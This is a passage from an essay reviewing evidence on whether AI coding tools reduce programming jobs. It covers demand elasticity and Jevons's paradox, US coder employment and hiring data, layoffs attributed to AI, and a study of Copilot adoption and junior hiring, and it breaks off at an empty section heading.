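*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulated labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people. With a price elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more from reduced hiring than from dismissals. At an elasticity of 4 it rose by only 0.7 points, and at 8 the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. AI did about a third of the work in each case, but when demand was very elastic, most of the AI's work was in new positions. The simulation doesn't establish which elasticity is realistic, but it does show that an elasticity above 1 may not protect people from AI that can do their jobs.

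According to the essay on Continuations, if AI removes 90% of the labour from each unit of output, customers must buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. That may be harder to reach if firms have to pay for the AI, because the price then won't fall by 90%. If the price only halves and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much software, and programmers' jobs fall by 72%. The elasticity would have to be about 3.3 to keep employment level.

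### Jevons's paradox

People who expect AI to create jobs for programmers often cite Jevons's paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and they found more uses for it. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) calls programming a Jevons story "so far", since better tools have repeatedly widened the range of software worth building. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes the same argument about those two professions.

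Commentators often blur the difference between cheaper AI and more productive programmers. Newport's *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* describes the argument in terms of productivity: if one programmer can do the work of five, companies might fire 80% of their programmers, or cheaper software might raise demand for them. In the simple case, employment rises only if the price elasticity of demand for software is above 1. At 1.5, a fivefold gain would more than double employment, and at 0.5 it would cut employment by 55%. Willison's *Jevons paradox* (2024) suggests that the price of writing code might fall and that engineers might also become more valuable to employers. The price could fall because cheap AI works alongside engineers, because it replaces them, or because engineers work faster, and each has a different effect on jobs.

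Different arguments that cheaper software can lead to more programming jobs are easy to confuse, which can make people too optimistic in two ways. Someone who shows that demand for software is elastic may overlook whether agents can replace programmers. Even if programmers are still essential, people may wrongly assume that any growth in demand will preserve jobs, when each project may need far fewer hours of programmers' work.

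The comparison with coal makes the problem harder to see, because a coal-fired engine can't run without coal, whereas a firm may be able to make some software without programmers. Even coal eventually had substitutes, and according to the essay on Continuations, Jevons was wrong about future demand for coal because he hadn't allowed for oil and natural gas.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, avoid this mistake by requiring both price-elastic demand and low substitution. In their example, a firm uses software and analysts to produce ten reports. If the software becomes twice as efficient and the firm keeps the same analysts, output rises to 13.3 reports when the two are hard to substitute for each other and 14.8 when they are easy to substitute. The firm gains more in the second case, but its analysts are at greater risk because the software depends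 on them less. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on both conditions and call Jevons's paradox only "loosely related" to their argument.

### Software jobs since 2003

The best evidence that demand has been growing fast enough to offset rising productivity is in Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026). The US employed a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Bessen estimates that real software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total real output has grown faster, by about 9.3% a year, so employers have needed more developers even though each one produces more.

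These productivity figures depend on a price index, because economists calculate real output by adjusting spending on software for changes in price. It is hard to say what a "unit" of software costs when the product keeps changing. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (Fleming, 2024) describes how US statisticians estimate price changes. For packaged software, they take the prices that publishers charge and subtract a fixed 3.192% a year to correct for bias. Firms don't sell the software they write for themselves, so for that the statisticians rely partly on programmers' wages, adjusted for estimated productivity.

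Other methods give very different results.

| Period | Software covered | Method | Average yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | Packaged | Official index | 4.2% |
| 1997–2003 | Packaged | Retail scanner data | 16.8% |
| 2015–2021 | All business software | Official index | 2.0% |
| 2015–2021 | All business software | Fleming's estimate | 6.4% |

The scanner estimate comes from *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes*, and the official figure follows from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) index for packaged software. Shops and businesses buy different mixes of software, which may explain part of the gap.

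Bessen's conclusion about jobs holds despite these disagreements. If prices fell four percentage points a year faster than he assumed, output and productivity both grew about four points faster too, so the difference between them, which is employment growth, stays the same. The apparent acceleration after 2022 also holds if the error in the price index was the same size before and after. It is less certain if AI changed the size of that error, and Bessen himself calls three years of data only suggestive.

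AI could have done that because of how statisticians measure improvements in software. When a new version of a program adds a lot of features, they ask the supplier what the features cost to develop and use that cost to measure how much the product improved. If AI cuts the cost of a feature from $1 million to $200,000, the feature counts for only a fifth as much as before, even if customers find it just as useful. The index would then miss much of what AI had contributed.

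The official figures don't show AI making software cheaper, at least up to 2024. The price of packaged software fell by about 2.3% a year from 2017 to 2022, then rose by 2.3% in total over the next two years. The price of software that firms write for themselves fell by only 0.6% over those two years, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Most other prices were rising, so software still became cheaper relative to most other things. But if suppliers were saving a lot of money with AI, either they weren't passing most of the savings on to customers or the official figures didn't capture the price cuts.

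Record employment also doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that software employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would have.

Output per developer has already risen by 150% since 2003, and Bessen asks why a further 50% gain should cost jobs. The answer may depend on how quickly the gain arrives. If output keeps growing at 9.3% a year, customers will take about four and a half years to absorb a 50% gain. If the gain arrives in two years, employment will fall for a while unless lower prices make demand grow faster than it has in the past.

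### How elastic is demand for software?

There is no reliable direct estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole. Researchers have used online sales data to estimate how buyers respond to the prices of particular packages, but those estimates include people who switch from one product to another, which moves work between suppliers and doesn't necessarily create more of it.

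A rough estimate from national data is no more reliable. According to official figures in Fleming's paper, real software investment grew by 9.0% a year from 2007 to 2021, while prices fell by around 2% a year. Dividing the growth in investment by the fall in prices suggests an elasticity of more than 4. With Fleming's own price index, real investment grew by 13.4% a year, and the same calculation gives about 2. Both estimates are above 1, but the calculation assumes that people bought more software only because it was cheaper. Over those years they also bought smartphones, moved their businesses online and became richer.

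Total spending on software rose by about 7% a year whichever price index is right. If causes other than falling prices would have raised spending by more than 7% a year at constant prices, the elasticity was below 1, and if they would have raised it by less, the elasticity was above 1. Growth in line with the US economy would account for about half of the increase, but nobody knows how much of the rest was due to falling prices.

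Narayanan and Kapoor base their view that demand is highly elastic on software's long growth. US programmer employment has risen from almost nothing around 1950 to millions, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. They contrast this with farming, where machines destroyed jobs because people can eat only so much. The history makes it plausible that there are still plenty of uses for cheaper software, but it has the same weakness as the national data, since much of the growth came from better computers and new inventions.

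Albrecht reports that workers receive 67% of the value added in the US industries that buy the most software relative to their size, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. This suggests that heavy use of software hasn't driven people out of those industries. But it is very weak evidence about programmers, because most of these workers use the software rather than write it.

The answer probably also differs between markets. People have limited time for phone apps, and total use of new apps stayed flat or fell as their number soared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more room for growth in business software, which can take over work that people still do by hand. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes a similar argument about projects that used to cost too much, but leaves open whether total demand will grow more than costs fall. Spending on business software has been growing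 for so long that its elasticity is probably above 1, but the evidence is too weak to say whether it is 1.2 or 3. If AI is a good substitute for programmers, that difference could determine whether they lose jobs.

### What happened in textiles

Elasticity can also change as prices fall. Bessen found that jobs in older industries grew for decades while machines were replacing most of the labour, and then declined sharply. Output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more workers. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, and cheaper cloth led to few extra sales. US factories weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

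Bessen's rough estimates of elasticity show the same change in three industries.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Faster automation doesn't explain the decline in textile and steel jobs. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* notes that productivity in both industries grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling.

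Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product much more than others. They will pay a high price for the cloth in a first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. A price cut therefore adds many new uses while the price is high, but few once it is low, because most uses are already affordable by then.

The same could happen with software. Suppose the possible uses of a kind of program are worth $1,000 each on average, with many worth less and a few worth far more (an exponential distribution, one of several that Bessen considers). Suppose also that labour is the only cost and that productivity keeps doubling.

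| Price | Uses worth paying for | Price elasticity | Programmers employed (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 2% | 4 | 100 |
| $2,000 | 14% | 2 | 369 |
| $1,000 | 37% | 1 | 502 |
| $500 | 61% | 0.5 | 414 |
| $250 | 78% | 0.25 | 266 |

Employment grows fivefold over the first two doublings and then falls by almost half over the next two, even though nothing about the technology has changed. Someone who saw only the first three rows would have no reason to expect the decline. The decline also comes sooner when progress is faster, since productivity takes about 18 years to double at 3.9% a year and about 12 years at 6.0%.

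Inventions can delay the decline in employment by creating unforeseen uses for a product, as smartphones did for software. Cloth has had fewer such uses, so comparing software to it may be too pessimistic. But employment could still peak in one part of the software industry, such as simple business websites, while it keeps growing in others.

Bessen thinks software employment could fall in two ways. Demand could be satisfied, or firms could produce software without any human labour, in which case more demand would not create jobs. But of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. He expects that, for the near future, firms will still need people to design new products and check that the software matches the design.

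Programmers could lose jobs well before AI does all the work. They would, for example, if AI did 90% of the work and the price of software only halved. Users who direct AI agents themselves may also do much of the new work. Schmidt (2026) quotes David Jayatillake's prediction that demand for software engineering will explode, but demand for software engineers "as we've known them" may not.

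## What has happened to the number of programming jobs

The US has a record number of software developers, according to Bessen, but programming jobs have grown much more slowly since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to measure how much of the slowdown is specific to people who write code. They compared growth before and after ChatGPT's release because that is probably when most managers first became aware of what AI might do for productivity.

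Before that date, the number of "coders" grew by about 4.9% a year, and since then it has grown by about 1% a year. Over three years, 100 coders would become 115 at the old rate but 103 at the new one. Employment can therefore reach a new high every year and still be well below its earlier trend.

### Who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto used O*NET, a US government database that rates how important skills are in each occupation. They counted an occupation as coding if computer programming scored above 2.76 out of 5. In 2022 these occupations employed about 5.7 million people, or 3.7% of US workers. Software developers made up 37% of this group, and computer scientists and web developers together made up another third. The group also included database administrators and astronomers, but not managers of computer departments, who scored just below the cutoff.

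O*NET has no programming score for software developers. When Crane and Soto estimated one from its list of developers' tasks, they got 2.28, too low to qualify. The list barely mentions coding and emphasises planning, gathering requirements and writing reports, much as people who think programmers are safe describe the job. Crane and Soto suspected that the estimate was wrong, so they looked at how people described their duties in a 2018 Census Bureau survey. Developers often mentioned writing code, and their answers resembled those of computer programmers, so Crane and Soto gave developers a score of 4. The answers were only a few words long and can't show how much time developers spend with users. The main result is similar without software developers.

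### Comparing coders with their colleagues

The number of coders may grow more slowly just because the industries that employ them do. To allow for this, Crane and Soto worked out how many coders there would have been if coders had remained a constant share of the workforce in each industry. For each month,

expected growth = Σ (share of all coders who work in an industry × growth in that industry's other jobs)

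where Σ means the total over all industries. Suppose 40% of coders work for software contractors, which cut their other staff by 5%, and 60% work for banks, which increase theirs by 2%. The number of coders should then fall by 0.8%, since 0.4 × (−5%) + 0.6 × 2% = −0.8%. If it falls by 3.8% instead, coders have done three percentage points worse than the people they work with.

Relative to this series, annual growth in coder employment fell by 3.2 percentage points after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval about 2.0 to 4.5). The drop was 3.6 points in industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders and 3.0 points in the rest. Coders were already falling behind the series by about one point a year before ChatGPT, so the yearly gap since then is larger than 3.2 points, but only the 3.2-point drop could be due to something that happened around 2022.

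Crane and Soto also tried the method on older cases. The number of US bank tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980 while banks' other employment grew, and the method correctly shows that something reduced the need for tellers in particular. Cash machines had taken over much of their work. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired tellers for each one. The method can't attribute that growth to the machines. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand, the method will leave out those gains too. It therefore comes closer to measuring the substitution effect than the total effect of AI on programmers' jobs.

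Some of the checks weaken the result. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also unclear. The gap between coders and the comparison series widened noticeably only in mid-2024, but a formal test found a change in the trend in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the end of the pandemic from the effect of AI.

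They found no break in coders' average pay in 2022, which is some evidence against a collapse in demand. But average pay can hold steady while pay for similar workers falls, if firms now employ a larger share of experienced people.

### The 500,000 missing jobs

Press accounts of the study give a shortfall of 500,000 jobs. The figure is in the paper, as a rough calculation of what a loss of 3% a year would mean over three years:

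5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000

Replacing 3% with the two ends of the confidence interval gives about 340,000 and 740,000, a range that covers only the statistical uncertainty.

Crane and Soto decline to conclude that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs. Most of the missing coders never had a coding job, and many will have found other work. Some may have become managers who use their coding skills in jobs that the study doesn't count as coding. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the method also misses people who went to work for themselves. If so, the true slowdown is smaller. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI creates by making the whole economy more productive.

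Employers may also have hired fewer coders because they expected AI to take over some of the work later. Hiring and firing both cost money, so a firm that expects this has a reason to leave vacancies unfilled now. That would still be displacement, since AI would have caused the fall in hiring, but hiring could recover if the expected gains didn't arrive.

### Why other counts look better or worse

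The official category of "computer programmers" is too small, and too hard to separate from software developers, to show how programmers in general are doing. It was already shrinking long before AI could code. Software developers outnumbered computer programmers by nearly five to one in 2022, so a rise of about 2% in developers would make up for a 10% fall in computer programmers. The two groups also describe their work in similar terms, so part of the category's long decline may come from employers changing job titles.

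Figures for whole industries can also mislead. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports that the US information sector employed 2.74 million people in November 2026, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier and about as many as in 2015. The sector includes software publishers and search engines, but also film studios, broadcasters and phone companies. Wolf Street attributes the decline to over-hiring during the pandemic and then to AI, without separating their effects, and adds that many of the workers now do similar jobs at workplaces classified under other industries.

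The information sector also leaves out computer systems design, the industry that employs the most coders. It employs about a third of them and consists largely of contractors who write software for other companies. The table, from Crane and Soto's data, shows how much the choice of industry matters. It covers everyone who works in each industry, including those who don't code.

| Average yearly growth in jobs | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since ChatGPT |
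|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Information sector | 1.2% | 2.4% | −2.8% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Since late 2022, the number of coders has stayed about level in the industries that rely on them most. Nearly all the growth has come from other employers, such as banks and manufacturers, though growth there slowed from about 3.9% to 1.9% a year. Technology companies can therefore be in a slump while the country employs a record number of coders.

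### Other explanations for the slowdown

A lot changed for technology companies in 2022 besides AI. US interest rates began to rise in March, which hurt firms that had expanded on borrowed money. People went back to shopping and socialising in person, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. Many firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Crane and Soto found that, by mid-2025, total employment in the industries that rely most on coders was almost exactly where it would have been if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. For those industries as a whole, the slowdown looks much like a correction after over-hiring.

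This doesn't explain why employment of coders fell relative to that of their colleagues. If a software firm responds to high interest rates by cutting a tenth of its coders and a tenth of its salespeople, coders remain the same share of its staff, and the comparison series falls along with coder employment. Interest rates or over-hiring could explain the gap only if they affected coders more than other staff at the same firms. They may have, because coders often build products that won't earn money for years, so a firm short of cash may cancel a new product before it cuts the people who sell the existing one. Firms may also have over-hired coders in particular, because coders were so hard to find in 2021.

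Changes to US tax law are another possible cause, and they affected coders more directly. Before 2022, companies could deduct all their research spending, which usually included developers' salaries, from that year's taxable income. A law passed in 2017 made them spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, starting in 2022. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends it all on developers. If it can deduct only a fifth of that in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 even though it has made no profit.

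Crane and Soto cite conflicting research on how much difference this made. One paper found that the law reduced spending on research. Another, which covered more firms over a longer period, found no reduction in the research that firms did themselves. The slowdown was also nearly as large in industries that rely less on coders, where the tax change should have mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so the tax rule is a poor explanation for weak hiring in 2026.

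Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a US bank moves its coding to India and keeps its other staff at home, coders become a smaller share of its US workforce, just as they would if AI had replaced them. In one of Crane and Soto's historical cases, US employment of data entry clerks fell well behind total employment in their industries from the 1990s, possibly because firms sent the work abroad. The method can detect an occupation's relative decline but not its cause. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that technology jobs are concentrating in the San Francisco Bay Area and that remote work is at a record low. Large-scale offshoring would probably have had the opposite effects, but this is only indirect evidence.

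AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but how much is very uncertain. AI is the simplest explanation for why employers in so many industries began to need fewer coders relative to other staff, and most occupations that make little use of it showed no similar slowdown. If the gap did widen in mid-2024, it did so before most programmers had coding agents, so the cause would have to be autocomplete, chatbots or employers' expectations. The study, published in March 2026, also came too early to show much of the effect of agents.

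### Vacancies and hiring

Vacancy figures are more up to date than employment figures, but they count job openings rather than people in work. On Indeed, a job site, US advertisements for software developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat from 2024. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 they had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen 7%. Developer advertisements were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which means they were about 37% below it in early 2025. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

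Rachitsky's figures are less encouraging. They come from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering jobs grew by 29% during 2024 and 15% during 2025, but by only 2.5% over the year to November 2026, and there were fewer that November than in March. These figures don't necessarily conflict with Indeed's, because Indeed carries advertisements from all kinds of employers and most software engineers work outside the software industry. Other US employers may still have been adding vacancies after technology companies stopped.

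General weakness in the US labour market can't easily explain the stall. Employers across the economy had 7.7 million openings in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026).

Rachitsky reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. The number has fallen every year since. But openings for engineers have risen by 44% since January 2024, while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, or asking for AI skills that few applicants have.

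Hiring can fall without the number of jobs falling, because many hires replace people who have left. Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers loses 200 a year to other employers and hires 200 to replace them. If only 100 leave the next year, the company can halve its hiring and still employ 1,000 engineers. Engineers changed jobs very often in the boom of 2021 and 2022, so some of the fall in hiring probably reflects people staying where they are, though it still leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

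If coding gets cheaper and deciding what to build becomes the bottleneck, companies might well want more product managers, whose main job is deciding. Rachitsky's data give mixed evidence of this. Openings for product managers have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Product managers' share of US hires in the main product roles also rose, from 16% in 2021 to 21%, but the number hired hasn't grown. Their share rose because companies cut hiring for the other roles more. Designers, who also study what users need, are doing worst of all, with demand at a record low.

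There is less evidence from outside the US. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that generative AI had barely affected workers' wages or employment. Their research covers several occupations, including software developers, and is useful evidence against an early collapse in jobs. But the data come from before coding agents became common, so the findings may not hold in late 2026.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

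Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) found that technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, more than any other industry and 16% more than in the same period of 2025. Employers across all industries announced 692,510 cuts, 41% fewer than a year earlier.

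Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, up from 54,694 a year earlier (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). The monthly counts were very uneven. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI through July (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) and 28% of November's 75,321, or about 21,000 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That leaves only about 9,000 for August, September and October together. AI's ability to do people's jobs can't have risen and fallen like that, but a few large announcements or a change in what executives choose to say can change the totals a lot.

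These figures are based on stated reasons, which nobody checks. They also cover every kind of worker, so the cuts reported at a technology company may be mostly recruiters or salespeople. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, is quoted in *Human Resources Director* as seeing no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers in large numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three well-known announcements from 2026 and concluded that AI had not been the main cause of any of them.

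- **Block.** In February the payments company announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She turned down a 75% raise and left.
- **Snap.** In April the social media company laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive mainly cited AI, which he said wrote 65% of the company's new code. An activist investor had been demanding cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many different roles, whereas cuts due to AI coding would probably have hit programmers throughout the company.
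- **Intuit.** In May the financial software company announced 3,000 cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News reports connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". He said the company was removing layers of management and jobs that consisted largely of coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they found "AI washing", in which companies present ordinary cost cutting as a result of AI, in every story of AI-driven layoffs in software engineering that they examined. They don't say how many stories they examined. In one survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than financial trouble.

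Their evidence is convincing about Intuit but less so about the others. A company may want to cut costs because of financial pressure and think it can manage with fewer people because of AI, so Block could have had both reasons. Takeda's experience suggests that Dorsey overestimated AI, but if he cut jobs because he believed in it, AI still contributed to the layoffs.

Such beliefs seem to matter a lot. In another survey they cite, of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% said their organisations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a sign that executives have fallen for a misleading story. But people still lost their jobs, even if some of their employers later have to hire replacements.

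### What companies tell the state of New York

Official filings attribute far fewer layoffs to automation than company announcements do. US law requires employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York added a box to its notice form that employers can tick if the layoffs are due to "technological innovation or automation". More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year without ticking it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, in a filing that covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state, or 0.2%.

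Nationally, the share of announced cuts that employers blamed on AI was about a hundred times as large. The figures cover different places and periods, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The incentives also differ. A chief executive may make a struggling company look modern by mentioning AI to investors, but gains nothing and may attract criticism by mentioning it to a labour department.

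The form may also discourage answers. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that New York never changed the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The state hasn't clearly defined "technological innovation or automation", and it isn't obvious whether a company should tick the box if AI was only one of several causes. The filings are good evidence that companies rarely report layoffs due to AI to the state, but they don't reliably show how often those layoffs happen.

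Later announcements have made it harder to dismiss AI as an excuse technology companies use for job cuts. In November 2026, consumer goods manufacturers and insurers also cited AI for cuts, and Andy Challenger of the firm that compiles the figures said they were tying it to long-term plans for how work would get done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry, while technology companies announced 44% fewer than in November 2025. Insurers employ many programmers, but the totals don't show how many of the planned cuts were programming jobs.

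Records of layoffs caused by AI may improve. Giella reports that Connecticut began asking about AI in layoff notices in October 2026. From July 2027, California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish totals every quarter. Even complete filings would not show the jobs lost when a company lets ten programmers leave over two years and replaces only six, because no one is laid off.

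## Which programmers firms have stopped hiring

To measure how much AI has reduced the hiring of programmers, researchers have to estimate how many programmers firms would have hired without it. That is difficult because the firms that bought AI coding tools early, unlike other firms, had hired very heavily in 2021 and cut back sharply in 2022, before they had the tools.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the adoption of GitHub Copilot at 5,414 large firms, which together employ about 38% of the US programming workforce, broadly defined. After November 2022, firms that bought Copilot at some point cut their technical hiring by about 10% compared with firms that never bought it, yet by the same comparison their technical staff grew by about 7%. Both differences largely reflect the after-effects of the 2021 boom, so this simple comparison is poor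 evidence that AI either destroys or creates programming jobs.

### Reviews already in the calendar

Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code. About once a year, each firm's legal, security and purchasing staff reviewed the contract with GitHub's sales team. To buy a new tool at any other time, a firm had to bring those people together specially.

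GitHub began selling Copilot to large firms in January 2023. Firms with a review that spring had an easy chance to buy it months before firms with a review in the autumn. GitHub had already recorded the review dates by December 2022, so they should have been unrelated to how many programmers each firm wanted to hire. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, because GitHub's salespeople had originally signed up the biggest customers early in the year. But the results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed large and small firms to follow different trends.

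Compared with firms still waiting for a review, firms four quarters past theirs were about 21 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot, and had about 7% lower technical hiring.

That 7% is an average over all the reviewed firms, most of which the review didn't influence. Some would have bought Copilot anyway, and others didn't buy it at all. If a review affects hiring only by getting some firms to buy Copilot sooner, those firms must account for the whole fall, so their own hiring must have fallen by much more than 7%. The calculation is

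effect of Copilot = effect of a review on hiring / effect of a review on adoption = −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34

The hiring effect of −0.34 is in logarithms, so firms hired *e*^−0.34, or 0.71, times as many people as they otherwise would have, which is 29% fewer. A firm that used to hire 55 technical staff a quarter would hire about 39. The 29% is the shortfall in the fourth quarter after the review, not a decline that repeats each quarter.

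The table gives the main results for that quarter, converted from logarithms.

| | Change at all reviewed firms | Implied change at firms that adopted because of a review | 95% confidence interval for the implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hiring | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Hiring of junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Hiring of experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
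| Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Departures of technical staff | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, so the figures of 29% and 40% are very uncertain. The evidence that hiring fell at all is somewhat stronger. Among all reviewed firms, the 10% fall for junior software engineers is statistically significant. The fall in technical hiring as a whole is significant in the monthly data but not in the quarterly data.

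Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the total number of technical staff, which is what they would expect so soon. The average firm employs 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month. With the estimated 7.6% drop in monthly hiring, it would end the year with 16 fewer people, or 2% of its technical staff. Firms also had about 14% fewer technical vacancies, although that estimate is uncertain too. The vacancies took no longer to fill, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people rather than that they couldn't find any.

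### Junior jobs with a lot of coding

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each technical job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and fixing code. They based the estimates on descriptions that people had posted on LinkedIn of jobs they started before Copilot's launch. The average was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 22% for quality assurance engineers, 15% for cybersecurity engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

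Hiring fell mainly in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding. Roles with more coding didn't lose significantly more hiring overall, and junior hiring didn't fall across all roles. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in the four roles with the most coding and positive in the four with the least. Raymond and Dillon calculate that 72% of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles before Copilot, and that adopting it reduced that share to 52%.

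"Junior" doesn't just mean new graduates here. The average junior software engineer had finished a bachelor's degree nearly five years before starting the job.

Raymond and Dillon conclude that firms kept hiring about as many experienced software engineers as before. But the table shows that the data are consistent with anything from a steep fall to a large rise, so they can't establish this. There is better evidence that hiring shifted towards experienced people. At firms that hired both groups, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell by about 15% in coding-heavy roles compared with other roles.

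Firms also seem to have become choosier about experienced software engineers. After a review, the ones they hired had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate. Firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of posts they filled with their own staff showed no clear change.

The direction of this change is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. These are averages for all reviewed firms, so they need the same scaling as the hiring figures. If Copilot caused the whole change, firms that adopted it because of a review hired people who were, on average, nearly seven years further past their degree than the people they would otherwise have hired. The average before Copilot was under nine years. In addition, about half of the job records don't include the year of the degree.

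### Could something else explain it?

Firms might review their GitHub contracts at the same time of year that they set hiring budgets. To test this, Raymond and Dillon pretended that each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring. The test is weak because it could cover only two quarters after the pretend review, and the real decline appeared mainly in the third and fourth. At two quarters, technical hiring had fallen by 3% after the pretend reviews and 5% after the real ones, and neither fall was statistically significant.

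Hiring in other occupations provides a more convincing test. Firms did not hire fewer accountants around the time of their reviews, so they had not frozen office hiring in general. They also did not cut hiring in technical roles with little coding, so they probably had not simply reduced their technology budgets.

Raymond and Dillon also looked for signs that firms were moving the work to India, where more than half of them employed technical staff. They found none. If anything, hiring may have slowed more in India than in the firms' home countries, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

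Copilot can't explain the whole slump in hiring, because firms that never bought it also cut their monthly technical hiring, from 2.7% of staff at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024. Across all the firms, quarterly technical hiring fell by 29% from 2022 to 2024, coincidentally the same as Copilot's estimated effect. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot. They get 51% by assuming that every firm that bought it reacted as strongly as those that bought it because of a review.

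The study covers large, established firms in their first year with Copilot. People these firms turned away may have found programming jobs at smaller employers. Small firms might also respond to cheaper coding by starting more projects and hiring more programmers. Managers may have made some of the cuts because of what they expect AI to do, rather than what it has done so far.

The data end in June 2025, when Copilot at these firms was mainly a tool for autocomplete and chat. Later that year, Anthropic and Cursor began selling versions of their coding agents for large companies. Agents can do more of a programmer's work, so they could make firms even less willing to hire juniors or start to affect experienced programmers. Cheaper software could also raise demand enough to offset this.

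Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. A tool that reduces hiring may appeal to employers but worry the programmers who use it, so it's unclear which result would suit the company. Checking the study would require GitHub's own contract records, which is a more practical concern.

### Young workers in other occupations

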